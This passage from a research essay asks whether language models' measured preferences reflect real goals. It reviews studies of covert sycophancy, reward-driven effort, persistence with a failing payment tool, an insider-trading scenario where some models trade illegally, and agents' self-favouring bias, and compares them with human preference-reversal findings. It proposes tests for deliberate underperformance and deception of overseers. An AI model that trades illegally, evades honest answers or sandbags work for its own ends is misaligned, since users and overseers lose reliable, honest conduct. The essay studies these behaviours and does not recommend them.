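In a second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from Quora. The researchers derived the other 20, which they called leisure questions, from what models wrote when told to write whatever they liked. Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to every category of Quora question. The gap between a model's most and least preferred categories was typically more than 600 Elo points, enough for the model to choose the preferred one about 97% of the time. Preferences were also similar across models, with a median rank correlation of 0.79 between pairs.

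The researchers then removed the position term and estimated how much particular features of a question raise or lower its appeal. Each percentage below is the chance that a model picks a question with the feature over an otherwise similar one at the reference level.

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|
| A very helpful answer is possible | +204 | 76% |
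| High risk that the answer causes harm | −120 | 33% |
| The honest answer would be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Obscene content | −463 | 7% |

These effects share a scale, so they can be weighed against each other. If they are additive, as the fitted model assumes, the chance to be very helpful doesn't make up for having to give an unwelcome answer, and models would choose a question with both features only about 35% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this avoidance covert sycophancy because, instead of flattering the user, the model passes over questions where honesty would displease them. The effect sizes depend on who labels the questions. Effects estimated from each model's own labels had a correlation of only 0.64 with those estimated from the consensus of all 20 models.

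The experiments show that models have orderly dispositions when they choose their own work, but not that questionnaire answers predict those dispositions, because Wang and colleagues never asked the models about the same tasks without requiring them to do the work. The model also stated its choice on the first line of its reply, before doing any of the work. A control group offered the same choices without the work would show whether the requirement changes them. If the two sets of choices matched, stated choices, which are easier to collect, would be a fair guide to this kind of behaviour.

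Models may also prefer leisure questions because the answers are the text they produce most readily. By construction, a good answer to a leisure question is close to what a model writes with no instructions. This is still a preference in Wang and colleagues' sense, a disposition to choose, but it is weak evidence about whether a model would give something up for an outcome in the world.

### Better work for a preferred outcome

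Zhou and Ackerman tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first fitted utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were political policies and numbers of people or animals saved, grouped by religion, country or species. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average and at least 88.9% in every case, so by the usual test these models had coherent preferences.

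The models then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese passages into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models compared the two pieces of work in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes, and a majority decided the winner. If the rankings measure anything like motivation, the work done for the preferred outcome should win more often.

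It won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The table shows this result alongside those for other prompt changes that Zhou and Ackerman tested with the same tasks and judges.

| What the first prompt had | What the second prompt had | How often the first won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
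| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No sponsor or outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The plea for effort clearly improved the work in 25 of the 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, so the models could produce better work and the judges could detect it. The preferred outcome did not clearly improve the work in any combination.

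The judges declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between preferred and dispreferred outcomes, and the win rates leave ties out. Counting each tie as half a win would lower the 51.2% win rate to about 50.6%. The judges could have missed small improvements in the tied comparisons. However, measurable features of the text, such as length and vocabulary, also hardly differed between the two conditions, whereas the plea for effort made reports on failures about 66 words longer.

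The size of the preference made no difference either. Zhou and Ackerman estimated that each extra unit of difference in utility between the two outcomes multiplied the odds of winning by 1.03, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.14. Even at the top of that interval, the average gap of 2.18 units would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 57%. Models did no better work when they could save 1,000 lives than in a competition with nothing at stake. Turning on reasoning for the essay task didn't change the result.

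### What a null result under hypothetical rewards shows

No sponsor existed, and the models could have worked that out. If they did, the experiment shows only that models don't work harder for rewards they don't expect anyone to deliver. The prompts may also have encouraged models to disregard the reward, since they told them to focus solely on the topic, project or passage in front of them. Zhou and Ackerman's best evidence against this explanation is the harmful condition, in which models did worse work when the same imaginary sponsor promised something harmful, so they evidently noticed the promised outcome.

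That reply is only partly convincing. Developers train models to avoid helping with harmful requests, and mentioning a harmful cause might trigger this avoidance whether or not the model treats the promise of funding as real. The harmful condition therefore shows that the text of a promise can affect the work, but not that the model treats the promise as real. A researcher could test this more directly by making the rewards real, for example by donating the money and including receipts from earlier rounds in the prompt.

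If the models did expect the reward, though, the result would count against reading fitted utilities as motives. In the inequality for deception, the goal's value has to outweigh the burden of pursuing it. Here the burden was taking a little more care over a short piece of writing, and the models didn't take that care even when offered outcomes near the top of their own rankings. It isn't obvious that extra care is a burden to a model, but the tedium results suggest that at least some kinds of work are.

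Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence that the preferred outcomes act as incentives, and that apparently misaligned preferences are "not necessarily a safety concern". The first conclusion fits their data. The second is harder to support from writing tasks, because a preference could leave the quality of a model's prose unchanged and still determine which action it takes, including whether it deceives an overseer. Zhou and Ackerman acknowledge that they did not test the newest frontier models and that preference-seeking behaviour could appear in other environments.

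### Advice, refusals and persistence

Some evidence suggests that preferences work through actions of that kind. According to Zhou and Ackerman, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' donation advice and refusals were consistent with their preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. A model that dislikes a cause might therefore advise against donating to it or decline to help it, without writing any worse when it does help.

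In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues measured how persistently models pursue an outcome with tools. They told Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to send 0.01 bitcoin to a named recipient, such as an animal charity or a political party. The payment tool always returned an error, and the researchers counted how many times the model tried before stopping. They ran the task 50 times for each recipient and excluded refusals. They also asked the model to rate from 0 to 100 how much it would like a $10 donation to go to that recipient.

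All three models made more attempts, on average, for recipients they said they liked more. The correlation between stated liking and average number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These estimates are imprecise because each model had only about 15 recipients. Calculated roughly, the confidence interval for Claude would run from about 0.2 to 0.9, and Gemini's would include zero. Even if the correlations are taken at face value, stated liking accounts for 38% of the variation in Claude's persistence and 18% of the variation in Gemini's.

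Having a choice seems to explain part of the remaining difference. Claude and Gemini made the most attempts when they could pick the recipient themselves, and fewer when the researchers assigned them the recipients they tended to pick. With a free choice, Gemini was still trying in 68% of runs when the researchers stopped them at 300 turns. GPT-5.5 showed no such effect, and its free-choice condition ranked ninth of 15 by number of attempts.

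Differences between the experiments could explain why this result appears to contradict the null result on writing. The recipient was part of the bitcoin task, whereas the sponsor's outcome was a side payment for unrelated work. The recipients also included some that models may actively dislike, and harmful outcomes did change writing quality. The attempts are evidence that an easily stated preference can show up in behaviour, but they don't measure the size of the tradeoff, because another attempt takes the model almost no effort and nobody offered it anything in return for stopping.

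### Whether measuring actions escapes the problem

If stated answers are a poor guide to behaviour, researchers could measure behaviour directly. Testing a model as an agent also resembles the situations that claims about scheming describe. But researchers still have to describe the scenario in words, and the model's behaviour may depend on the wording as much as its stated answers do.

Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn designed a well-known scenario of this kind, in which a model manages investments for a struggling company, receives an insider tip, and must decide whether to trade on it illegally. In a later online post, other researchers reported rerunning the scenario on seven models released in late 2024 or 2025. They wrote 36 variants that kept the dilemma but changed the names, wording, formatting or minor numbers, or rewrote the text entirely, and ran each variant 300 times.

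GPT-5, gpt-oss-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to make the illegal trade in every variant. The other four models made it in some variants, and for three of them the rate ranged from 0% to between 70% and 88% depending on surface details alone. When only the invented company name changed, Llama 3.3 70B made the trade in 43%, 53%, 77% or 88% of runs. Each name had 300 runs, so the sampling error on each figure is less than 3 percentage points. The odds of an illegal trade were about ten times higher at the highest rate than at the lowest.

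A few of the variants may have changed more than surface details. A full rewrite can make the manager sound more or less worried about discovery, and readers can't check whether this happened because the researchers did not publish the texts. Changing the company's name doesn't raise this problem, because the name gives a model no reason to think the trade is safer or more profitable.

The refusals are weaker evidence of stability than they look. If a model never makes the trade in 300 runs, its true rate could be as high as about 1%. If a change of wording raised the rate tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, a test of 300 runs would still show no illegal trades about 97% of the time. A rate of zero in every variant suggests that the decision isn't close, but it doesn't show how much pressure would change the decision. To find out, a researcher would have to raise the stakes until the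 model starts to make the trade, as one raises a price to find an indifference point.

All four models that made illegal trades did so more often with the original published wording than on average across the variants. The researchers suggest that the original may contain subtle cues that the variants removed, or that the models may have learned the behaviour from published descriptions of the scenario. Either way, rerunning only the published version would have overestimated how often these models break the law in this kind of situation.

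Betley and colleagues found that one added instruction can change what agents choose in a much more ordinary task. They asked coding agents to pick the best of four answers to each question in a spreadsheet. The same model had written all four, but the labels attributed them to different models. The agents favoured answers attributed to more capable models, and Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, also favoured answers attributed to Claude Opus 3 over those attributed to OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI's agent, Codex, did the reverse in one of two sets of questions. When the researchers added an instruction to judge fairly, Claude Code's bias disappeared but Codex's did not. A researcher who had included that instruction from the start would have concluded that only Codex favours its own developer's models.

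An agentic test observes what a model does, so nobody has to infer its actions from its answers. That also makes sensitivity to wording harder to explain away. If a model's stated price for a life changes with the phrasing, the phrasing may only be distorting its report of a steady preference. But if a model breaks the law under one company name and not under another, its behaviour has changed, and a single fixed goal strength can't explain the difference unless the name also changes what the model expects to gain or lose.

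Researchers who want to predict behaviour in deployment need to know how much a model's behaviour varies across wordings, as well as the average. An average rate of 50% could mean that a model makes the trade half the time under every wording, or always under half of the wordings and never under the rest. In the second case, a company that tested one prompt and found no violations could find that the model breaks the law every time once someone edits a sentence.

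## Whether human inconsistency weakens the artifact argument

The exchange rates that researchers measure in language models change with the wording of the question, the response format and the surrounding task. One could conclude that the models have no goals at all. This artifact argument has three steps:

1. The measured strength of a model's goal depends on how researchers ask about it.
2. A real goal has a strength that doesn't depend on how anyone asks.
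3. The measurements therefore show no goal, only a product of the method.

The parity reply is that people's answers also depend on how a question is asked, yet people clearly have goals. If the argument proved that models have no goals, it would prove the same about people, so step 2 is probably wrong. This reply assumes that the magnitudes measured in people are unstable, which psychologists and economists have disputed for more than fifty years.

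### People who choose one gamble and put a higher price on another

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students pairs of gambles with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In each pair, the students picked the bet they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet.

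The 173 students chose the safer bet about half the time but gave it the higher price only 12% of the time. Of these students, 127 priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The students did not seem indifferent when they chose. On a scale from 1 (slight preference) to 4 (very strong), they rated their preference for the safer bet at 3.10 on average when their prices later contradicted the choice and 3.06 when their prices agreed with it.

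Lichtenstein and Slovic then ran one version with buying prices and another with real money. In the real-money version, 14 students gave every answer three times, heard their earlier answers before giving the last one, and played the bets on a roulette wheel. For *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972), they moved the test to a Las Vegas casino, where a professional dealer ran it for 44 volunteers who played with their own money. The table shows how often prices contradicted choices, as a share of the times people chose each bet.

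| Participants | Price requested | Chose the safer bet, priced the riskier one higher | Chose the riskier bet, priced the safer one higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students, no money at stake | Selling | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students, no money at stake | Buying | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students, real money | Selling | 56% | 11% |
| 44 casino players, real money | Selling | 81% | 10% |

Seven of the casino players were dealers, and one player lost $82.75, so neither inexperience nor trivial stakes can fully explain the reversals. The casino game also included unfavourable bets, for which players named what they would pay to avoid playing. When players chose the riskier of two such bets, they then priced it as the worse one 76% of the time. A habit of asking too much for everything would have produced the opposite pattern. However, Lichtenstein and Slovic had to exclude about a third of the unfavourable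 pairs, mostly because players had priced one bet as good and the other as bad.

A person can be consistent within each format and still contradict themselves between formats. Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed a student who had chosen the safer of two bets in all three rounds but had priced the riskier one higher each time. He had priced the safer bet at 400 points in every round and the riskier one at 500, 650 and 550.

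Careless mistakes around a single true preference can't explain the results either. Let *p* be the probability that a person truly prefers the safer bet, and suppose that people sometimes report the opposite by mistake, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. Let *a* be the share of answers that favour the safer bet in both formats and *d* the share that favour the riskier bet in both. Let *b* be the share that choose the safer bet but price the riskier one higher, and *c* the share that do the reverse. The error rates then cancel, which leaves

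p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

In the first experiment, the shares *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* were 0.085, 0.425, 0.031 and 0.459, which makes the right-hand side about 0.29. However, p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25, its value when *p* is one half, so no single preference combined with random error of this kind can produce these answers. The other two student experiments also gave impossible values.

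### Attempts to remove the reversals

Many economists suspected a flaw in the experiments. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran a series of their own, openly designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics. The reversals persisted, although the design addressed 13 possible objections described in Slovic's review *The Construction of Preference* (1995). For example, participants might have lacked incentives, bargained out of habit when naming a selling price, had no way to say they were indifferent, or behaved oddly because psychologists ran the sessions.

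Grether and Plott concluded that even the simplest human choices may not involve optimisation of any kind. This is close to the artifact argument applied to people. But their conclusion is only about whether people's choices maximise some quantity, and a person can want things without maximising anything.

A comparison between lives and money produced a larger reversal. Slovic describes a problem about two highway safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between the programmes, 67% picked the one that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same problem with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied that they would choose the programme that saved more lives. These people presumably cared about saving lives, but a researcher couldn't tell from their answers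 how much money a life was worth to them.

The usual gap between people's selling and buying prices can also be large. In the 1971 experiments, selling prices for the riskier bets averaged $3.56 above their expected value, while buying prices averaged 4 cents below it. These averages are hard to compare because different students priced different bets. Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler ran a better comparison in 1990 with coffee mugs. The median owner wanted $7.12 to sell a mug, and the median buyer offered $2.87. People who could choose between a mug and cash valued the mug at $3.12, so most of the gap came from owning it.

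### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested whether an irrelevant number could set a person's price. The researchers showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that either answer could lead to a real purchase.

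The table divides the students into fifths by social security number. The two ratios are calculated from the average prices.

| Social security digits | Keyboard | Trackball | Ratio | Rare wine | Average wine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $16.09 | $8.64 | 1.9 | $11.73 | $8.64 | 1.4 |
| Second fifth | $26.82 | $11.82 | 2.3 | $22.45 | $14.45 | 1.6 |
| Middle fifth | $29.27 | $13.45 | 2.2 | $18.09 | $12.55 | 1.4 |
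| Fourth fifth | $34.55 | $21.18 | 1.6 | $24.55 | $15.45 | 1.6 |
| Highest fifth | $55.64 | $26.18 | 2.1 | $37.55 | $27.91 | 1.3 |

Students whose arbitrary numbers were in the highest fifth priced the keyboard 3.5 times as high as those in the lowest fifth, but in every fifth the keyboard's price was between 1.6 and 2.3 times the trackball's. The arbitrary number mostly raised or lowered all of a person's prices by a similar factor. More than 95% of the students also valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one.

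The 95% figure comes from easy comparisons between similar products, so it doesn't show how consistently people rank very different things. The order was less stable between categories. Students in the second fifth offered more for the average wine than for the trackball, while students in the fourth fifth did the reverse. Each fifth had only 11 students, so this could be chance.

The students might have known little about keyboards and wine, so Ariely and colleagues had people price an unpleasant sound that they had already heard. In one experiment, 132 participants first considered hearing it again for 10 cents or for 50 cents, or were given no amount to consider. Over nine rounds with real payments, the 10-cent group asked for an average of 40 cents and the 50-cent group for 60 cents, and the difference did not shrink with experience. The prices still rose sensibly with the length of the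 sound, averaging 28 cents for 10 seconds, 49 cents for 30 seconds and 66 cents for a minute.

In another experiment, with sounds ten times as long and payments about ten times as large, 90 students took the starting figure from the first three digits of their social security number. Those with low numbers asked for an average of $3.55, and those with high numbers asked for $5.76. The same students then ranked the sound among 11 annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk. Their starting figure had no detectable effect on where they ranked it.

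This looks like a stable ranking without a stable magnitude. But *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports three studies in which people sometimes had no settled sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. In those cases, even whether people ranked having the experience above not having it depended on the method.

Ariely and colleagues explain the orderly prices by memory. A person starts with a wide range of acceptable prices, and something irrelevant determines where in that range the first answer falls. The person then remembers that answer and tries to keep later ones consistent with it. To test this, they had 44 students price three different sounds, each after considering a different payment. One group considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents, and the other considered the same payments in reverse order. For the last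 sound, the group that began with 10 cents asked for 45 cents, although it had just considered 90, and the group that began with 90 cents asked for 63 cents, although it had just considered 10.

If this is right, orderly answers don't prove that people or models have stored values. As Ariely and colleagues note, the economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that shoppers who picked at random from what they could afford would still buy less of a good as its price rose.

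### Constructed or discovered preferences

Slovic concludes that people often construct their preferences while answering. For complex or unfamiliar choices, they use whatever strategy the question suggests, such as comparing the options on their most important feature. A constructed preference is still real in the sense that it guides the choice, and the person may defend it. After the real-money experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students whose prices had contradicted their choices. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after learning how an opponent could use the contradiction to take their points repeatedly. Two insisted that their original answers showed how they really felt.

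Charles Plott, who had tried to remove the reversals in 1979, proposed an alternative in 1996, the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to find out which choices satisfy them. Their first answers may be impulsive, and the inconsistencies should fade as they learn the task. On this view, many of the unstable answers in psychology experiments come from people who are new to the task.

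Several findings support Plott. Slovic reports that experiments by Chu and Chu and by Cox and Grether eliminated preference reversals in market settings with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Collins and James (2015) say only that the published version of the Cox and Grether study reduced the reversals. In 2005, Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found no gap between buying and selling prices for mugs when they trained participants in the pricing procedure, gave them paid practice and kept their answers anonymous.

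Familiarity with a good also seems to make people's choices more consistent. In a 2003 study, the economist John List gave people at a sports card show one of two collectibles of similar value and offered to swap it for the other. Dealers swapped nearly half the time, as expected if owning an item made no difference, but ordinary visitors swapped only about a quarter of the time. This could be partly because people who are reluctant to part with things don't become dealers.

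The type of prize also affects the reversal rate, even without practice. Slovic reports that 41% of answers were reversals when the bets had cash prizes, compared with 24% when the prizes were things like cinema passes and restaurant dinners.

Consistency after practice isn't always evidence that people have discovered a preference. Someone who loses money whenever their prices contradict their choices can stop the losses by adopting any consistent set of prices. To show discovery, a researcher would have to show that people who begin from different prices end up at the same one. Ariely and colleagues tested this with auctions for the unpleasant sound, in groups of six to eight people. Bids within each group moved closer together over nine rounds, but the price they moved toward depended on the arbitrary amount the group had first considered. The average payment per sound was 59 cents in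 groups that had first considered $1 and 8 cents in groups that had first considered 10 cents.

Nine rounds is a short time, and the sound had no price outside the laboratory, so this result doesn't refute Plott for goods that people trade regularly. The evidence as a whole suggests that people's prices become stable for familiar goods with frequent feedback and remain easy to influence elsewhere. Hardly anyone has practice in trading lives for money or loyalty for safety, so for such goals the comparison with people favours the parity reply.

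### What the parity reply establishes

The artifact argument fails as stated whether Slovic or Plott is right. If Slovic is right, step 2 is false. If Plott is right, step 2 needs a qualification, because the strength of a real goal would become independent of the method used to measure it only after practice. Researchers would then have to give a model that practice before concluding anything from its unstable answers.

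Step 3 is also ambiguous. "The measurements show no goal" could mean that they are evidence that the model has no goal, or only that they aren't evidence that it has one. The parity reply answers only the first, stronger reading. A random number generator also gives inconsistent answers, and human inconsistency doesn't suggest that the generator has goals.

Instability can still be evidence against a goal, though weaker evidence than the artifact argument assumes. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model with a goal would give unstable magnitudes 70% of the time and a model without one would do so 95% of the time. A researcher who initially thought there was a 50% chance that a model had a goal should lower that to 42% after seeing unstable magnitudes. The first figure is as high as 70% because people have goals and still give inconsistent answers.

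People also sometimes answer questions without having any opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call these answers non-attitudes and distinguish them from constructed preferences, which carry some information about what the person cares about. They cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people gave almost random answers on some issues when asked the same political questions months apart. A defender of the artifact argument could say that a model resembles these respondents more than it resembles someone pricing a gamble. This is a fair challenge to the parity reply, and answering it requires knowing which kind of inconsistency the model shows, not just that humans are inconsistent too.

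The parity reply also makes it harder to predict scheming from a measured goal strength. If people have goals without fixed strengths, then a model may also have a goal without a fixed *G* to put into the inequality for deception. The psychologist David Krantz, whom Slovic quotes, suggests that people may have nothing to maximise and that they solve problems with many goals that have no common measure. Parents who can't name a consistent price for their child's safety might well lie to protect the child. We expect this from how parents behave, and a questionnaire about prices would add little.

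A range can still support a prediction where a single number can't. Ariely and colleagues give the example of a shopper who would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine. The shopper refuses at $40 and buys at $3, but at $25 an irrelevant detail may decide. The same reasoning applies to goals. Suppose a model's measured *G* varies from 3 to 12 depending on the question. If deception is worthwhile only when *G* is above 15, none of the measurements predicts it, and if the threshold is 2, all of them do. At the earlier threshold of 5, the measurements conflict, and the wording of the situation might well decide what the model does. Reporting the range is therefore more useful than reporting the average.

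### Where the comparison with people breaks down

The strongest evidence that people have goals comes from their needs and behavior. They need food, shelter and sleep, and they work for years to get them. They raise children, save for retirement and give up pleasures for long-term projects. This evidence remains when their answers in pricing experiments turn out to be arbitrary, which is why the artifact argument sounds absurd when applied to people. For a language model, answers to questions are often the main evidence. The few tests of whether models act on their stated preferences have produced mixed results, so there is much less other evidence when the answers prove unstable.

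Lasting stakes also give people a reason to notice contradictions and correct them. The students who learned how an opponent could drain their points would have lost something by leaving their answers unchanged. A model that contradicts itself in two separate conversations has no record of the contradiction and usually loses nothing by it. Its failure to correct itself is therefore only weak evidence that it has no settled preference to discover.

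However, if Ariely and colleagues are right, much of people's consistency comes from remembering earlier answers, which a model can't do when it answers each question in a separate conversation. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o's choices predicted most of its held-out choices, and that agreement must have come from training or from features shared by the prompts. Agreement across separate conversations is therefore better evidence of a stable disposition than the same agreement within one person's session. But the disposition could be a learned estimate of what most people value rather than a goal.

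It is also unclear whether a model corresponds to one person. Ajayi and colleagues describe a dispute between researchers who think models have stable values and those who see them as collections of possible characters with no stable identity, a view they attribute to Shanahan and colleagues. If different prompts bring out different characters, the model is more like a group of people, and two conflicting answers may be no more inconsistent than two people who disagree. This supports the parity reply in one respect, because each character might have steady goals, but it gives up the claim that the model as a whole has them.

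Models can also repeat human inconsistencies without sharing their cause. If a model reverses its preferences because people do so in the text it learned from, the similarity isn't independent evidence that it has anything like human goals, and it isn't evidence against goals either.

Training on human feedback could pass raters' inconsistency on to models more directly and so cause some of the models' instability on questions of value. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two sets of human ratings of the kind developers use to train models. When they removed the least consistent raters, the majority view of whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

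Philosophers have drawn different conclusions from inconsistent human preferences. In 1991, Daniel Hausman criticised economists for protecting a single tidy theory of choice from the evidence on preference reversals. His criticism suggests rejecting the theory, not the idea that people have preferences. Douglas MacLean considered medical consent when a doctor's description of the options helps to create the patient's preference, so that the doctor is doing more than informing the patient. He concluded that doctors should take more care and involve patients more, not that patients have no preferences to respect. By analogy, a researcher's prompt may help to create a model's preference, and the researcher then shares responsibility for the result.

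*Incoherent Values?*, by Ajayi, the philosopher Seth Lazar and a co-author, takes a stricter view of models. It argues that we can't trust an agent if its choice in one situation doesn't help us predict its choice in a related one, even if each choice is reasonable on its own. The parity reply doesn't answer this argument, which concerns predictability and not whether goals exist. People pass this test well enough for everyday trust, despite the arbitrary prices they put on things, partly because others can watch their conduct for years.

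### Evidence that would make the comparison fair

Ghafouri and colleagues list four signs of a genuine preference in people. Three are close to repeatability, invariance and predictive value, and the fourth is that a person's answers fit with their related attitudes. Researchers could look for the same signs in models, but they shouldn't demand perfect consistency, because people regularly fail tests of invariance. The right standard is how much people's answers shift when they are asked the same questions as the models.

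In a rough comparison on gambles, four recent models were about as inconsistent as people. Choices and prices conflicted in 46% of pairs among the 173 students and in 37% among the 14 who played for money. In the gamble experiment on the models, the rates were 48.4% with the least reasoning and 30.7% with the most. The comparison is rough because each human figure compares a person's choices with that same person's prices, whereas the model figures compare answers from separate conversations.

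A closer match to Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment would put the choice and both prices in one conversation, in random order and with unrelated work in between, as the students had. If the model's answers were consistent within each conversation but differed between conversations, the model would resemble a group of people with different preferences. It would resemble one of the students if its answers contradicted each other within conversations, in the same direction each time. The goods would also need to be unfamiliar, so that the model couldn't reproduce a published result.

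The auction experiment suggests a way to test whether models have discovered preferences. A researcher could start each conversation with a random sum, ask the model to price outcomes it might care about, and then let it practise with feedback on its contradictions. If conversations that began with different sums ended with similar prices, that would suggest the model had discovered a preference. If each conversation became consistent around its own starting sum, the practice would have taught consistency without revealing how strong any prior preference was. The feedback would need to be neutral about which price is right, since the model could otherwise converge on whatever the feedback seems to reward.

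The most important comparison is between human conduct over years and a model's conduct over many separate tasks. A researcher could give a model tasks in which it can advance some outcome only by doing its assigned work less well, and never mention that outcome as a goal in the prompts. The tasks should differ in wording and in the character the model plays. If, as a coding agent, a tutor and a financial adviser, the model did worse work to advance the same outcome, that outcome would be a much better candidate for a goal of the model than one it ranked highly in a questionnaire. If it did so only as one character, the goal would belong to that character, but overseers would still have reason to worry if users often encountered that character.
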